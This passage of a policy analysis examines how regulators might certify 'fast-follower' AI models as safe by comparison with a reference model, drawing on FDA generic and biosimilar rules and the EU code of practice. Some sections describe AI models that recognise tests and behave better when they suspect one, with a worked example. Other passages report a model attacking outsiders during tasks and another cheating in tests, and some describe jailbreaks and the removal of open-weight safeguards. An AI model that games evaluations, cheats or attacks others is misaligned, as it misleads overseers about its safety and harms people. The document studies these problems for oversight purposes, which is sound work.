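The same thing can happen with models. If the requests are so crude that any model refuses them, every follower will pass. Poor scoring can also hide a real difference. Suppose the reference model's true rate of harmful answers is 5% and the follower's is 8%, a difference of three points. If the scoring program misses half the harmful answers, the measured rates will be 2.5% and 4%, and the difference of 1.5 points will fall within a two-point margin. In Gringras's study, scoring refusals by keyword instead of with another model would have created, reversed or exaggerated four of five exploratory findings.

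The best check is to include a model that should fail the test. *Equifinality* did something like this with a design known to differ from the others, and found a clear gap, which showed that its measurements were sensitive enough. For a follower, the tester could make a slightly worse copy of the reference model's results by replacing a random 8% of its answers with answers it gave to the same requests with its safeguards off. With the rates of 60% and 8% used earlier, the copy would be about four points worse. If the copy passed a two-point test, the tester would know that the test was faulty.

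That check doesn't catch models that recognise tests. Suppose both models behave perfectly whenever they suspect a test:

| | How often it recognises the test | Harmful answers when it does not | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 20% | 5% | 4% |
| Follower | 80% | 15% | 3% |

The follower looks safer in the test, but it would be three times as dangerous in real use, where it doesn't suspect that it is being tested. Testing it with more requests would only make the tester more confident of the wrong answer. The worry is realistic because AISI found that newer Claude models suspected a test far more often than Mythos 5 did.

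Testers can make a model less likely to recognize a test by basing requests on real conversations and giving agents realistic workplaces. They can also estimate how often each model suspects a test and refuse to certify equivalence when the rates are far apart. Neither measure is reliable if a model can suspect a test without revealing it in what it writes. Testers can partly avoid this problem for dangerous requests by removing the model's refusals and measuring what it can do. They have no similar option for misconduct that a model begins on its own, so a good result there should count for less.

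### A sample protocol

The following protocol compares a follower with a reference model that has already made a full safety showing. The figures are illustrative.

1. **Name what is under test.** The regulator lists the exact versions, the settings and tools, and three dangers: help with cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and hijacking of agents. It tests each model in the form available to attackers. For an open-weight follower, that includes a version that the tester has spent a fixed sum on altering, and the regulator says beforehand whether that version must pass.
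2. **Fix the limits.** For each danger, the follower may be at most two points worse than the reference model, and it must also stay below an absolute ceiling. It has a separate margin for refusing legitimate requests. The tester publishes the analysis plan before running anything. *SafeStart* recorded a digital fingerprint of its analysis program before generating any answers for its second set of requests, so that a later change would show.
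3. **Write new requests.** An independent tester writes 3,400 unrelated requests for each danger and keeps them secret. If a pilot shows that the two models tend to fail on the same requests, about 1,800 may be enough.
4. **Run the models side by side.** Both receive the same requests in the same weeks, because old results for the reference model may not hold against new jailbreaks. Each request goes to each model ten times, and it counts as a failure if any of the ten answers is harmful.
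5. **Attack both equally.** Two teams of similar skill get the same budget and swap models halfway through. The tester measures their best attacks on requests that the teams haven't seen.
6. **Check the test.** The tester includes the reference model without safeguards and the slightly worse copy. Experts who don't know which model wrote an answer check a sample of the scores. If the copy passes, the whole test is void.
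7. **Decide.** The follower passes if, for every danger, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the difference is below two points and it meets the other limits. The analysis treats related requests as a group.
8. **Report every attempt.** A follower that is exactly two points worse has a 2.5% chance of passing once, but about a 40% chance of passing at least once in 20 tries. The developer therefore has to submit failed tests, as makers of generics do.

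The main comparison would produce about 110,000 to 200,000 answers. That is feasible for short requests, since Gringras scored more than 60,000. Writing thousands of distinct questions about biological weapons may be harder than running them, so the regulator may have to rely more on expert judgement for that danger. Hijacking and cyberattack tests that need long agent runs would also have to be smaller. With 400 runs per model, the smallest practical margin is about five points.

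The protocol covers some risks much better than others:

| Risk | How far the protocol covers it |
|---|---|
| Harmful answers to the kinds of request tested | Well |
| Jailbreaks and hijacking | Up to the skill and budget of the attackers |
| Long attacks on computer networks | Roughly, because only a wide margin is affordable |
| Misconduct nobody asked for | Poorly, if the models recognise tests |
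| Alterations to open weights | Only those the tester tried |
| Harm that builds up over months, such as to users' mental health | Not at all |
| Rare disasters and dangers nobody has thought of | Not at all |

For harm that builds up slowly, a regulator can follow users after release, as registries did with hip implant patients. Waiting for results does not help with a rare disaster. Comparing the new model with the reference model gives little reassurance either, because nobody has measured how often the reference model would cause such a disaster.

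## Where the comparison with drugs fails

A regulator learns less from even a well-run comparison of two AI models than the FDA learns about a generic drug from a few dozen volunteers' blood samples. The FDA can rely on those samples because the generic contains the same molecule as the original, and because companies, doctors and courts have spent a century developing rules for medicines. Fast-follower models lack most of these advantages, though new laws could provide some of them.

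Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, set out what the support consists of. They define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. They argue that it works for drugs under certain conditions:

- The regulator can identify what it is approving, usually a particular molecule.
- It knows which companies develop drugs and can observe their trials.
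- Scientists know most of the ways a drug can injure people and can measure how often each one happens.
- A company can't easily sell an unapproved drug in secret, partly because insurers won't pay for it.

AI meets each of these conditions less well. Carpenter and Ezell were writing about full approval of the most advanced models, so some of their objections don't apply to followers. Testers know better what to look for in a follower, because they have already studied its reference model. But unreported training runs are a bigger problem with followers. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that data centre owners could spot such a run by its size, and a follower's smaller run is easier to miss.

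### Equal scores from different causes

If a generic drug produces the same blood levels as the original, that is evidence that it has the same side effects, including ones its own study didn't look for. Equal scores on a safety test don't give the same assurance about behavior the test didn't cover. One model may refuse questions about nerve agents because its training covered the subject broadly, while another refuses because it reacts to certain words. Both would do equally well on a test that used those words, but the second would do much worse on a test that avoided them.

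Biosimilars are a closer comparison than generics. A biosimilar is a near copy of a biological drug, which is usually a large protein that living cells produce. Cells never make such a protein in exactly the same way, so the copy can only be highly similar. Congress created a separate route for biosimilars in 2010. By October 2025 the FDA had approved 76 of them, compared with more than 30,000 generics, according to HHS's *FDA Moves to Accelerate Biosimilar Development and Lower Drug Costs* (2025). The maker has to show that there are no "clinically meaningful differences" from the original, as Goodwin's *New FDA Guidance Aims to Simplify the Biosimilar Approval Process* (2025) explains. The work runs roughly as follows:

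1. The maker measures the original's quality attributes, such as the protein's structure and how it binds to its target.
2. It ranks them by how likely each is to affect safety, effectiveness or the patient's immune response. Center for Biosimilars notes that some critical attributes can't be compared numerically.
3. It measures the same attributes in its own product and compares the two.
4. It compares blood levels in people and checks for immune reactions.
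5. Until recently, it generally also had to run a comparative efficacy trial, in which some patients take the copy, others take the original, and researchers compare how well the treatments work.

The FDA now wants to drop the last step, a trial comparing efficacy, for most biosimilars. These trials take one to three years and cost $24 million on average. In its October 2025 draft guidance, *Scientific Considerations in Demonstrating Biosimilarity to a Reference Product*, the agency concluded that laboratory comparison is generally better than a trial at detecting differences.

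Suppose 90% of patients respond to the original drug and 88% respond to a copy that is 20% less potent. The drop is small because the usual dose is more than most patients need. A laboratory test would easily detect the 20% loss of potency, but a trial would need about 5,100 patients in each group for a 90% chance of detecting the two-point difference in response.

The draft guidance is not binding, but the FDA has continued in the same direction. A second draft could halve the cost of blood-level studies, saving about $20 million per product, according to Goodwin's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance Further Streamlining Biosimilar Development* (2026). In August, 안 reported that the agency was moving towards requiring efficacy trials only where the science calls for them (*美, 바이오시밀러 '비교임상' 부담 낮춘다···"시장 진입 확대*, 2026). Biosimilar makers welcome the change and want laboratory comparison to become the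 default. The association representing the makers of original drugs disagrees with them, according to Eglovitch's *Industry spars over FDA plan to cut comparative efficacy studies for biosimilars* (2026).

The FDA's acceptance of a cheaper comparison may give only limited support to abbreviated approval of AI models, because the FDA attaches conditions. JD Supra's *FDA Moves to Streamline Biosimilar Development* lists three: the products must be highly purified and easy to analyse, scientists must generally understand how the quality attributes affect patients, and a blood-level study must be feasible and relevant. As with generic skin creams, a trial may still be necessary where blood levels reveal little, according to RAPS's *FDA proposes to cut comparative efficacy study*.

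A follower would fail the second condition. Its developer can list every parameter in the model, but nobody can reliably predict from them how the model will respond to a dangerous request. Researchers are trying to learn how to do this through interpretability, the study of a model's inner workings. When Carpenter and Ezell wrote, most of that work was on small models, and it was unclear how much it could reveal about large ones. An AI regulator therefore has to observe how models behave. The equivalent for drugs is the efficacy trial, which the FDA considers less sensitive.

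| Product | What it shares with the original | What the regulator compares |
|---|---|---|
| Generic drug | The same molecule | Blood levels |
| Biosimilar | A very similar protein | Structure and function in the laboratory, blood levels, immune reactions |
| Follower | Similar capabilities | Behaviour in tests |

A rule can make up for some of this by requiring testers to use unfamiliar wording and several languages, and developers to hand over their training records, much as the FDA requires details of how a company makes a drug. A shorter assessment makes sense when a company slightly changes a model that a regulator has already assessed in full, because the new version shares nearly all its parameters with the old one. A competitor's follower rarely does. Even a follower trained by distillation, which copies another model's answers, may arrive at those answers differently.

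### Safeguards that can't travel with the weights

A downloaded model has none of the filters, monitoring and account checks that protect a closed one unless the person running it adds them.

The filtered model in the earlier example answered only 4 of 100 dangerous requests. To match it, an open-weight follower would have to refuse the other 96 through training alone, and keep refusing them after attackers had tried to remove its safeguards.

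Dangerous drugs also need safeguards outside the product, but the law can rely on licensed people to provide them. For example, a pharmacist who must check a patient's test results before dispensing a drug can lose their licence for failing to do so. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the medical professions and the courts developed alongside the FDA and control how people use drugs after approval. Comparable institutions for AI are still at an early stage.

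A rule can fix this fairly easily for a closed follower. The regulator would approve the model together with its service, and the developer would have to apply again before publishing the weights, because the public would be getting a different product.

With an open-weight follower, the regulator could put the duty on companies that host the model for customers. Carpenter and Ezell consider approving the companies that deploy models as well as those that develop them. They warn that deployers often have less expertise, less money and less information about the model, and that a regulator would find it especially hard to check their compliance when the weights are public. A duty on hosts would still protect against casual misuse, since many people can't run a large model themselves, but it wouldn't stop a criminal group with its own hardware.

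The developer of an open-weight model can rely only on safeguards built into the model itself. The most promising option is to remove dangerous knowledge before release, but when Moonshot tried to remove hacking skills, the model still solved 81% of the test tasks. If the leading model relies heavily on filters, the two products won't be equivalent however the comparison is designed, so a regulator would have to decide openly whether the benefits of open weights justify an exception.

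### Changes after release

A drug maker can't get one product approved and then sell a different one under that approval. Under FDA guidance, a company that changes how it makes a biosimilar must assess the effects and show that the change doesn't harm the product's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency. The same company controls the product before and after the change, so the agency knows whom to hold responsible.

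Anyone can alter an open-weight model, so a test of the released version doesn't cover altered versions. Carpenter and Ezell see this as a problem of definition, since the regulator has to decide how much a model can change before it counts as a new product that needs approval.

They also point out that altering models makes evidence about their safety harder to combine. When thousands of patients take the same molecule, doctors can pool their reports, and a rare side effect eventually becomes visible. If 500 altered versions of a model are in use and one helps somebody carry out an attack, investigators may not be able to tell whether the other 499 have the same fault.

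The best available fix is the one in the sample protocol, which is to test a version of the model that experts have altered on a fixed budget. But the result goes out of date. If an alteration costs $100,000 today and the price halves every six months, it will cost about $6,000 in two years, and the weights will still be in circulation. The regulator could require a larger budget to allow for this, but more models would then fail. Developers might also find ways to make a model resist harmful alterations, though Carpenter and Ezell treat that as an open question.

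The law could also require anyone who publishes an altered version to test it again. Regulators could enforce that against an identifiable company, but hardly against someone who uploads a file anonymously.

Closed models change too, sometimes every few weeks, but the responsible company is known. A regulator could require it to report significant changes and repeat the relevant tests. Even then, the record with drugs suggests that regulators shouldn't rely on promises. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The drugs' makers had agreed to carry out 85 further studies, but five years later they had completed only 26.

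### Harm to strangers

A drug's benefits and most of its harms fall on the same person. A patient with cancer may accept a treatment that damages the heart, and the FDA can weigh one effect against the other for such patients. Antibiotics are one exception, because their overuse breeds resistant bacteria that infect other people. For AI models, harm to others is a central concern. For example, a customer could benefit from using a model to break into a hospital's network, while the harm would fall on patients who never chose to use it.

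Even two models with the same rate of harmful answers can do different amounts of harm to strangers. Suppose both answer 5% of malicious requests. One is available only to verified businesses and receives 1,000 such requests a month, while the other is free to download and receives 20,000. The first gives 50 harmful answers a month and the second gives 1,000. The margin should be stricter when the follower will reach many more people than its reference model, or reach them without any checks.

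Deliberate misuse also makes test results less stable. If a drug injures the liver of one patient in 10,000, it will probably do so at about the same rate next year, because nobody is trying to make it happen more often. If one wording in 10,000 gets a harmful answer from a model, an attacker can use software to find that wording and then publish it. Anyone who copies it may then get a harmful answer almost every time.

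Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop, who wrote *Safe before sale* for the Ada Lovelace Institute, favour approval before sale but accept part of this objection. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *An FDA for AI?*, Stein said that the FDA's model is mainly for risks that are "clearly discoverable in clinical trials". Dunlop added that rules for companies assume some goodwill, and that dealing with bad actors also requires other people to report what goes wrong.

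Carpenter and Ezell go further and doubt that anyone can assign probabilities to many of the harms. They distinguish harms that experts can list but can't put a number on from harms that nobody has imagined yet. They compare attack testing with the stress tests that regulators use to find out whether a bank would survive a crisis. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell also warn against the opposite mistake of imposing the harshest rule whenever somebody can imagine a catastrophe.

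Rules could require tests by skilled attackers and set an absolute limit on each danger, which would help protect people who had no say in the choice of model. But no rule can make testers look for a danger that nobody has thought of.

### Access to the reference model

A generic's maker needs samples of the original drug to compare its product with, and can normally buy them. But some makers of original drugs blocked these purchases. The Congressional Research Service's *The CREATES Act of 2019 and Lowering Drug Prices* describes how they cited the safety restrictions on dangerous drugs as a reason to refuse. According to the FDA, their contracts with wholesalers also limited sales to competitors. These tactics delayed some generics and stopped others.

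Congress responded in December 2019 with the CREATES Act, which lets the developer of a generic or biosimilar sue for samples. The text in U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* sets out how this works:

1. The developer sends a written request to a named officer of the company that sells the original.
2. If the drug has strict safety controls, the developer also needs authorisation from the FDA, which has 120 days to give it. For tests on people, the developer must show that it will protect them about as well as the existing controls do.
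3. The seller has 31 days to supply enough of the drug for testing. It can't charge more than the latest wholesale list price or attach extra conditions.
4. If it doesn't, the developer can sue. A court that finds for the developer orders the sale and makes the seller pay the developer's legal costs.
5. If the seller had no legitimate business reason for the delay, it must also pay a penalty, which can be as high as its revenue from the drug since the deadline. A company earning $10 million a month that held out for six months could owe $60 million.

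The seller isn't liable if the developer then handles the drug carelessly. The threat of a lawsuit seems to work. In the first case under the act, Teva sued Amicus for samples of a drug for Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder, and dropped the suit once Amicus agreed to supply them (Pink Sheet, *Generic Sample Access Process For REMS-Protected Brands Now Includes Agency Timeline*).

AI developers have no such duty, and their contracts can hinder a comparison. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* forbid customers to use its services "to build a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". A developer that tested its follower model against Claude to win approval might break that rule, depending on how a court read "build".

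Anthropic has a better reason for its restriction than a drug company has for withholding pills, because a competitor can train a model on the answers it collects. But a safety test produces fairly little text. A comparison with 200,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each would produce 200 million tokens, a twentieth of what was used to distill DeepSeek-R1 into the smaller Qwen models. This is probably too little to copy a broad set of skills but might be enough to copy a narrow one. A thorough comparison also includes runs with the reference model's safeguards off, and no leading developer should have to give a competitor that access.

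An AI version of the CREATES Act should therefore give access to an independent tester, who would report the results without passing on the answers. The other provisions would carry over well, including the deadline, the price limit, a penalty linked to revenue and protection for the leader if the tester is careless. This problem with the drug comparison is the easiest to solve by law.

Safety evidence is harder to obtain for a leading AI model than for an original drug. Makers of generics don't need to see the original's trial results, because the FDA already has them and has judged them. For AI models, Carpenter and Ezell found that developers were reluctant to share information, that their documentation was inconsistent, and that some may not record their internal tests in detail. They contrast this with American banking, where government agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners and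 receive hundreds of figures from each bank every quarter. A right to test the leading model would be much less useful without a regulator that already held a full file on it.

### Paying for the evidence

Drug trials are expensive, and no company would want to pay for them if a competitor could use the results the next day, so American law makes the competitor wait. After the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient, it must wait five years before accepting an abbreviated application for a copy, or four if the applicant challenges a patent. New clinical studies of an existing ingredient can earn three years of exclusivity, according to the FDA. These periods are separate from patents. The Congressional Research Service's *Drug Pricing and the Law* explains that this exclusivity stops competitors from relying on the original drug's clinical data. A competitor that ran its own full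 trials could still apply.

A smaller scheme is closer to what AI would need. Companies used to have little reason to study how their drugs affect children, because children are a small market. The FDA can now ask in writing for such a study, and a company that completes it on time gets six more months of protection from competitors. For a drug with $1 billion in annual sales, the extension protects about $500 million.

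Nobody offers AI developers a similar bargain. If the law let followers rely on the leader's safety evidence from the first day, the leader would pay for the tests and its competitors would share the benefit. The leader would then have a reason to test less or publish as little as possible.

Exclusivity would be hard to transfer to AI because models age so quickly. A five-year term would outlast several generations of models. A three-month term would achieve almost nothing, since the best open-weight models are already only about three months behind the leading ones. Six months might be long enough to matter, but it would also protect the leader from cheaper competitors. Exclusivity would also be a reward only where the law required a full safety showing.

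Charging followers a fee to rely on the leader's safety evidence would do less damage than giving the leader exclusive rights. If a leader spent $1 million on an assessment and four followers later relied on it, an equal split would have each of the five pay $200,000, so the leader would get $800,000 back. A regulator could also borrow from the scheme for children's medicines by requesting particular studies, such as tests of how well a new filter resists attacks, and paying for them directly. Either arrangement should reward the evidence without restricting who can use the safeguards, because the public is safer when every developer can copy a filter that works.

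### What survives of the analogy

Carpenter and Ezell think the greatest obstacles to drug-style approval for AI are enforcement and the lack of established ways to measure catastrophic risk, though they don't say such approval is impossible. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines already on sale and remove bad ones. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies didn't have to prove that their drugs work until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that AI regulators could also start with lighter rules, such as reporting requirements, and learn from them. Their main worry about this approach is that regulators might learn too late, after a harm that is impossible to recover from.

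Much of the approach used for drugs would work for a closed follower. A regulator can hold the company responsible, inspect its service, compare the follower with its reference model on particular dangers, and repeat the tests when either model changes. Little of this carries over to an open-weight follower beyond the principle that the developer must provide evidence before release. That evidence would have to measure the altered model by itself against an absolute limit, because a downloaded file has no equivalent of the leader's filters and account checks.

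Equivalence cannot yet replace a safety showing in either case, though it does for generics. Biosimilars suggest how that could change. The FDA approved the first one in 2015 but did not propose dropping most efficacy trials until ten years later, after it had seen how differences found in laboratory tests related to results in patients. An AI regulator could build a similar record by requiring full safety showings now and checking which test results predicted harm once people were using the models. If some tests proved reliable, followers could later rely on those alone.

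## The European code's rule for "similarly safe or safer" models

The European Union already has a small version of abbreviated approval for AI models, in Appendix 2 of the Safety and Security chapter of its code of practice, published on July 10, 2025. The code is voluntary, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. Developers that sign it can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by following the code, while others have to show this some other way. The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, whose capabilities create what the Act calls "systemic risk", a risk of very large-scale harm.

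The full process comes first, because the appendix only shortens it. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set out four steps that a signatory must complete before it puts a model on the EU market:

1. It identifies the systemic risks. Four are always on the list: weapons of mass destruction, large cyberattacks, loss of human control, and manipulation of large numbers of people.
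2. It analyses each risk by testing the model and estimating how likely and how severe the harm would be.
3. It decides whether each risk is acceptable, using criteria that it has written and justified itself.
4. If a risk is not acceptable, it adds protections and starts again.

The developer describes all this in a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. The developer doesn't have to wait for the office to approve the model, so even the full process is less strict than the FDA's.

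### The conditions

A signatory that wants to use the shortcut needs a "safe reference model". A model can serve as one if:

- It has been through the full process, with a finding that its risks are acceptable, and the AI Office has its Model Report. A model that was on the market before the code came out needs none of this.
- The signatory has "sufficient visibility" into its architecture, capabilities, propensities and safeguards. The code assumes this for the signatory's own models. It also assumes it for any other model if the signatory has everything it would need to do the full assessment itself, "including the model parameters".
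- There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model then counts as "similarly safe or safer" if:

- The signatory foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question.
- Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all no higher than the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The signatory may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
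- The signatory knows of no difference between the models, in safeguards or anything else, that would foreseeably make the new one materially riskier, and has no other reasonable grounds to think it is.

A model can qualify as similarly safe or safer for one risk and not for another, so good results on manipulation don't make up for weak protection against biological weapons. Each comparison also covers only one version of each model, so a finding about a version with filters doesn't automatically apply to the same model without them.

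The benchmark condition compares capabilities, not safeguards. A high score on a test of virology knowledge counts against a model because it suggests that the model could help someone make a weapon. Suppose two models get the same score, but one refuses 95% of dangerous requests and the other refuses 40%. Only the condition about known differences would prevent the second model from qualifying.

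That condition works best when a company compares a new model with its own earlier ones. A signatory has to test its own safeguards, including against jailbreaks and attempts to remove them through further training, so it can compare results across its models. It rarely has equivalent results for a competitor's model. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* adds that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

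### How large a "negligible" margin is

The code doesn't specify the size of the margin. "Margin of error" usually refers to the uncertainty of a measurement, and under that reading a small test would allow a bigger gap than a large one. Suppose the reference model answers 60% of 200 questions correctly and the new model answers 62%. If the results are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from the new model being about 8 points worse to 12 points better. The two-point gap is well within the margin of error, but the new model could be much more capable.

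However, the appendix also requires signatories to allow for measurement errors, and for missing information about the reference model, with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". A strict developer might therefore require the whole confidence interval to show that the new model is no more capable than the reference model. With 200 questions, the new model would have to score at most about 50%.

Because a new model must pass all the benchmarks, the result depends mainly on the margin the developer chooses. With no margin, a new model exactly as capable as its reference has roughly an even chance of scoring no higher on any one benchmark, and about a one in a thousand chance of passing all of ten independent benchmarks. If the developer allows a gap of two standard errors on each, the chance of passing all ten rises to 79%.

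In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, Martino Lena (2026) objects to this kind of discretion. Lena argues that developers still partly define compliance by their own criteria, and that nobody requires them to disclose these as choices. Appendix 2 is somewhat better, because a signatory that uses it must justify in its Model Report how both models meet the conditions, so the AI Office can at least see the margin and challenge it.

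### What the status excuses

| Duty | When the developer can skip it |
|---|---|
| Having independent outside experts test the model before release | For each risk where the model qualifies |
| Giving outside evaluators free access after release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards | For each risk where the model qualifies |
| Updating the Model Report every six months, if the model is among the developer's most capable | If the model qualifies for every risk identified |
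| Publishing a summary of the Model Report | If the model qualifies |
| Publishing a summary of the company's safety policy | If all the company's models qualify |

The code's other requirements still apply. The developer has to identify the risks, test the model itself, decide whether the risks are acceptable, put safeguards in place and send the AI Office a Model Report. After release, it must keep monitoring the model and report serious incidents, within two days if the model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

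Skipping the outside tests could still let a developer release a model about a month earlier if they would otherwise follow the developer's own tests, because the code treats 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations.

But the shortcut lets developers skip the wrong part of the work. A generic drug's maker skips trials that somebody has already done, and the FDA still judges whether the generic matches the original. Under Appendix 2, the developer decides for itself that its model qualifies, then repeats most of its own testing and skips the outside checks. It would be safer to let the developer repeat less of its own testing and have an outsider check the comparison.

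### When a reference model loses its status

If new evidence shows that a reference model was not safe, any signatory that relied on it has six months to find another suitable reference model or complete everything it had skipped. This is stricter than American medical device law, which lets makers keep using recalled products as predicates.

AISI's findings about Claude Mythos 5 show how this might happen. If a model attacks outsiders while carrying out a task, there are reasonable grounds to doubt that its risk of escaping human control is acceptable. If Anthropic had used Mythos 5 as the reference for a smaller model, the company would probably have had to choose a different reference model.

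Six months is a long time for a model that may last only 10 to 15 months, and the smaller model could stay on sale throughout. Another part of the code may require faster action. A signatory must update its Model Report within a reasonable time if a serious incident involving "a similar model" materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The code's definition of a similar model includes the reference model.

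The code is less clear about predicate creep. A reference model must have completed the full process. The passage on models that lose their status refers to the "exempted and/or reduced parts" of that process, which suggests that a model approved through the shortcut has not completed it and can't be the reference for the next one. This reading would prevent chains of small increases in risk, but the code doesn't state it outright. It is probably right, because signatories are meant to interpret the code's provisions in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk.

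### Models from before the code

Accepting every model that was already on the market resembles what Congress did with medical devices in 1976. The consequences should be milder, because a new model can't score materially higher than its reference, a limit that device makers didn't face. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting named OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the most advanced models of July 2025. A developer can't use any of these as the reference for a model that matches the leaders of late 2026.

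A model as capable as those could still be dangerous, though. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for companies that want to follow the code, has a section for the "similarly safe or safer" rule, but its example for biological and chemical weapons also treats similarity to other models as a reason to require safeguards. The developers of Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think all took precautions in case their models could help novices make such weapons. Under the template, a company presumes that any model that scores similarly to these on biology benchmarks is equally dangerous, unless later evidence shows otherwise. The company must then check the identity of customers who want advanced help in this area, monitor use and filter the model's answers, and it can't publish the weights.

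Claude Opus 4 could therefore trigger strict protections under METR's template and also serve Anthropic as a reference model under Appendix 2 without a full assessment. METR presents the template as an example, not necessarily its ideal policy. Still, the template's presumption suits followers better than the code's shortcut does. A follower's developer can compare benchmark scores without seeing inside the reference model, and the comparison adds protections instead of removing checks.

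### The exemption from security duties

The code has a separate exemption from the duty to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose parameters anyone can download, so a model that only matches the open-weight model is not exempt.

This exemption applies the marginal-risk argument to theft, so the open-weight model doesn't have to be safe, and its developer doesn't need to have signed the code or assessed the model. Under Appendix 2, by contrast, a developer can't rely on a comparison with a dangerous reference model.

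The exemption covers more closed models as open-weight models improve. If the AI Office measured capability with a broad index like Raschka's, the release of Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights would have exempted most closed models more than about three months behind the leaders. But the code doesn't specify which capabilities count. A closed model could be worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro overall but better at designing a pathogen, and so still be worth stealing. Comparing models on each danger separately, as Appendix 2 does, would solve this.

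If an open-weight follower doesn't qualify as "similarly safe or safer", its developer has to secure the weights like any other developer until it publishes them, when the security duties end.

### How three followers would fare

Suppose Z.ai had signed the code and wanted to use Claude Opus 4.6, a closed American model that GLM-5.2 roughly matched in cybersecurity, as the comparison model. Z.ai could study Opus 4.6 through its public interface, but it couldn't inspect the parameters or the safeguards that Anthropic keeps private. It might argue that it could still see enough, because the code only describes when visibility is assumed and doesn't rule out other cases, but that argument would be hard to defend.

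GLM-5.2 would probably not qualify as "similarly safe or safer" on biological weapons, even with Anthropic's cooperation, because it has known differences that make it riskier. CAISI found that it answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and anyone who downloads it can run it without filters.

If both companies had signed the code, the AI Office would hold reports on both models. It could compare them itself without showing either company the other's secrets, much as the FDA relies on an original drug's file when it reviews a generic. Appendix 2 doesn't provide for this and leaves the comparison to the signatory.

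Moonshot made both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, so it would meet the visibility condition. But even if it had also signed the code and put K3 through the full process, K3.1 Pro would not qualify as "similarly safe or safer" for cyberattacks. It scored far higher than K3 on Moonshot's own hacking test, although Moonshot had removed hacking data from its training. K3.1 Pro could in principle qualify for another risk, such as manipulation, if its scores there had not risen.

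**A follower of an assessed open-weight model** has the best chance of meeting the rule. Suppose Amazon has put its open-weight model Ergo through the full process, and a smaller developer that has signed the code then produces a model that matches it. The smaller developer can download Ergo, run any test on it and find out how easily its safeguards can be removed. Neither model has filters once people download it, so the comparison needn't account for them.

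The follower could still lack enough visibility into Ergo, because a full assessment also draws on information about the training method and data, which downloading the parameters doesn't provide. A developer that built its model by training Ergo further would have the strongest case, because the two models would share most of their parameters.

Appendix 2 most benefits developers that release less capable versions of their own models. Google, for instance, could compare a new Flash model with the larger Gemini model it was distilled from. But a less capable model isn't always safer. In Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated far more often than the stronger Gemini 4 Neon. A difference like that should count against the smaller model when the risk is loss of control, whatever its benchmark scores.

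Appendix 2 has nearly the opposite effect on competition from the Hatch-Waxman Act. It mainly helps a leading company extend its own range of models, while a rival that matches a closed model has to complete the full process.

### Who has signed, and whether anyone has used the rule

In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories to the whole code, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as well as Amazon and Mistral, which publish model weights. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba, MiniMax and StepFun were not on the list.

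All the Chinese followers whose safeguards CAISI, AISI and FAR.AI tested therefore come from companies that can't use the rule as signatories. But GovAI notes that the code informs how the Commission judges developers that comply by other means, so a company such as Z.ai might still argue that its model meets the rule's conditions.

No signatory appears to have announced using the rule. This is weak evidence that none has, because developers send their justification to the AI Office, and a model's "similarly safe or safer" status exempts them from publishing a summary. A short public notice naming the new model, the reference model and the risks covered would let the public know when a developer uses the rule, and would take almost no effort.

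### Guidance since enforcement began

The Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2, 2026. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24. Developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their safety duties.

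Official guidance on the safety chapter has so far not covered Appendix 2. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), from October, interprets the rules on who inside a company is responsible for managing risk. The AI Office has also published a workshop report, the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on what should make outside evaluators qualified and independent. There is no sign that the Commission has revised the appendix or explained how large a "negligible" margin can be.

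The experts who led the drafting asked for continuing guidance and for a review about every two years, which would put the first one in mid-2027. The AI Office needn't wait for that review, because it chairs a taskforce of signatories meant to get companies to apply the code consistently. The taskforce could agree on a margin for each risk and rule out chains of comparisons.

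## Which followers existing and proposed laws reach

The EU's code matters to a follower's developer only if the AI Act classifies the model as one with systemic risk. Every law on advanced AI needs a test like this to pick out the few models it covers from thousands of others. Lawmakers have mostly based the test on the computing used in training, the developer's revenue or spending, or the model's capabilities. The Center for Data Innovation warns in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) that a broad test would put needless rules on fairly harmless models. With followers, the danger is usually that the test is too narrow to cover them.

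### Computing thresholds

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on "frontier models". Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that all three define such a model as one trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, while the EU's threshold is 10^25. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 operations, below both thresholds.

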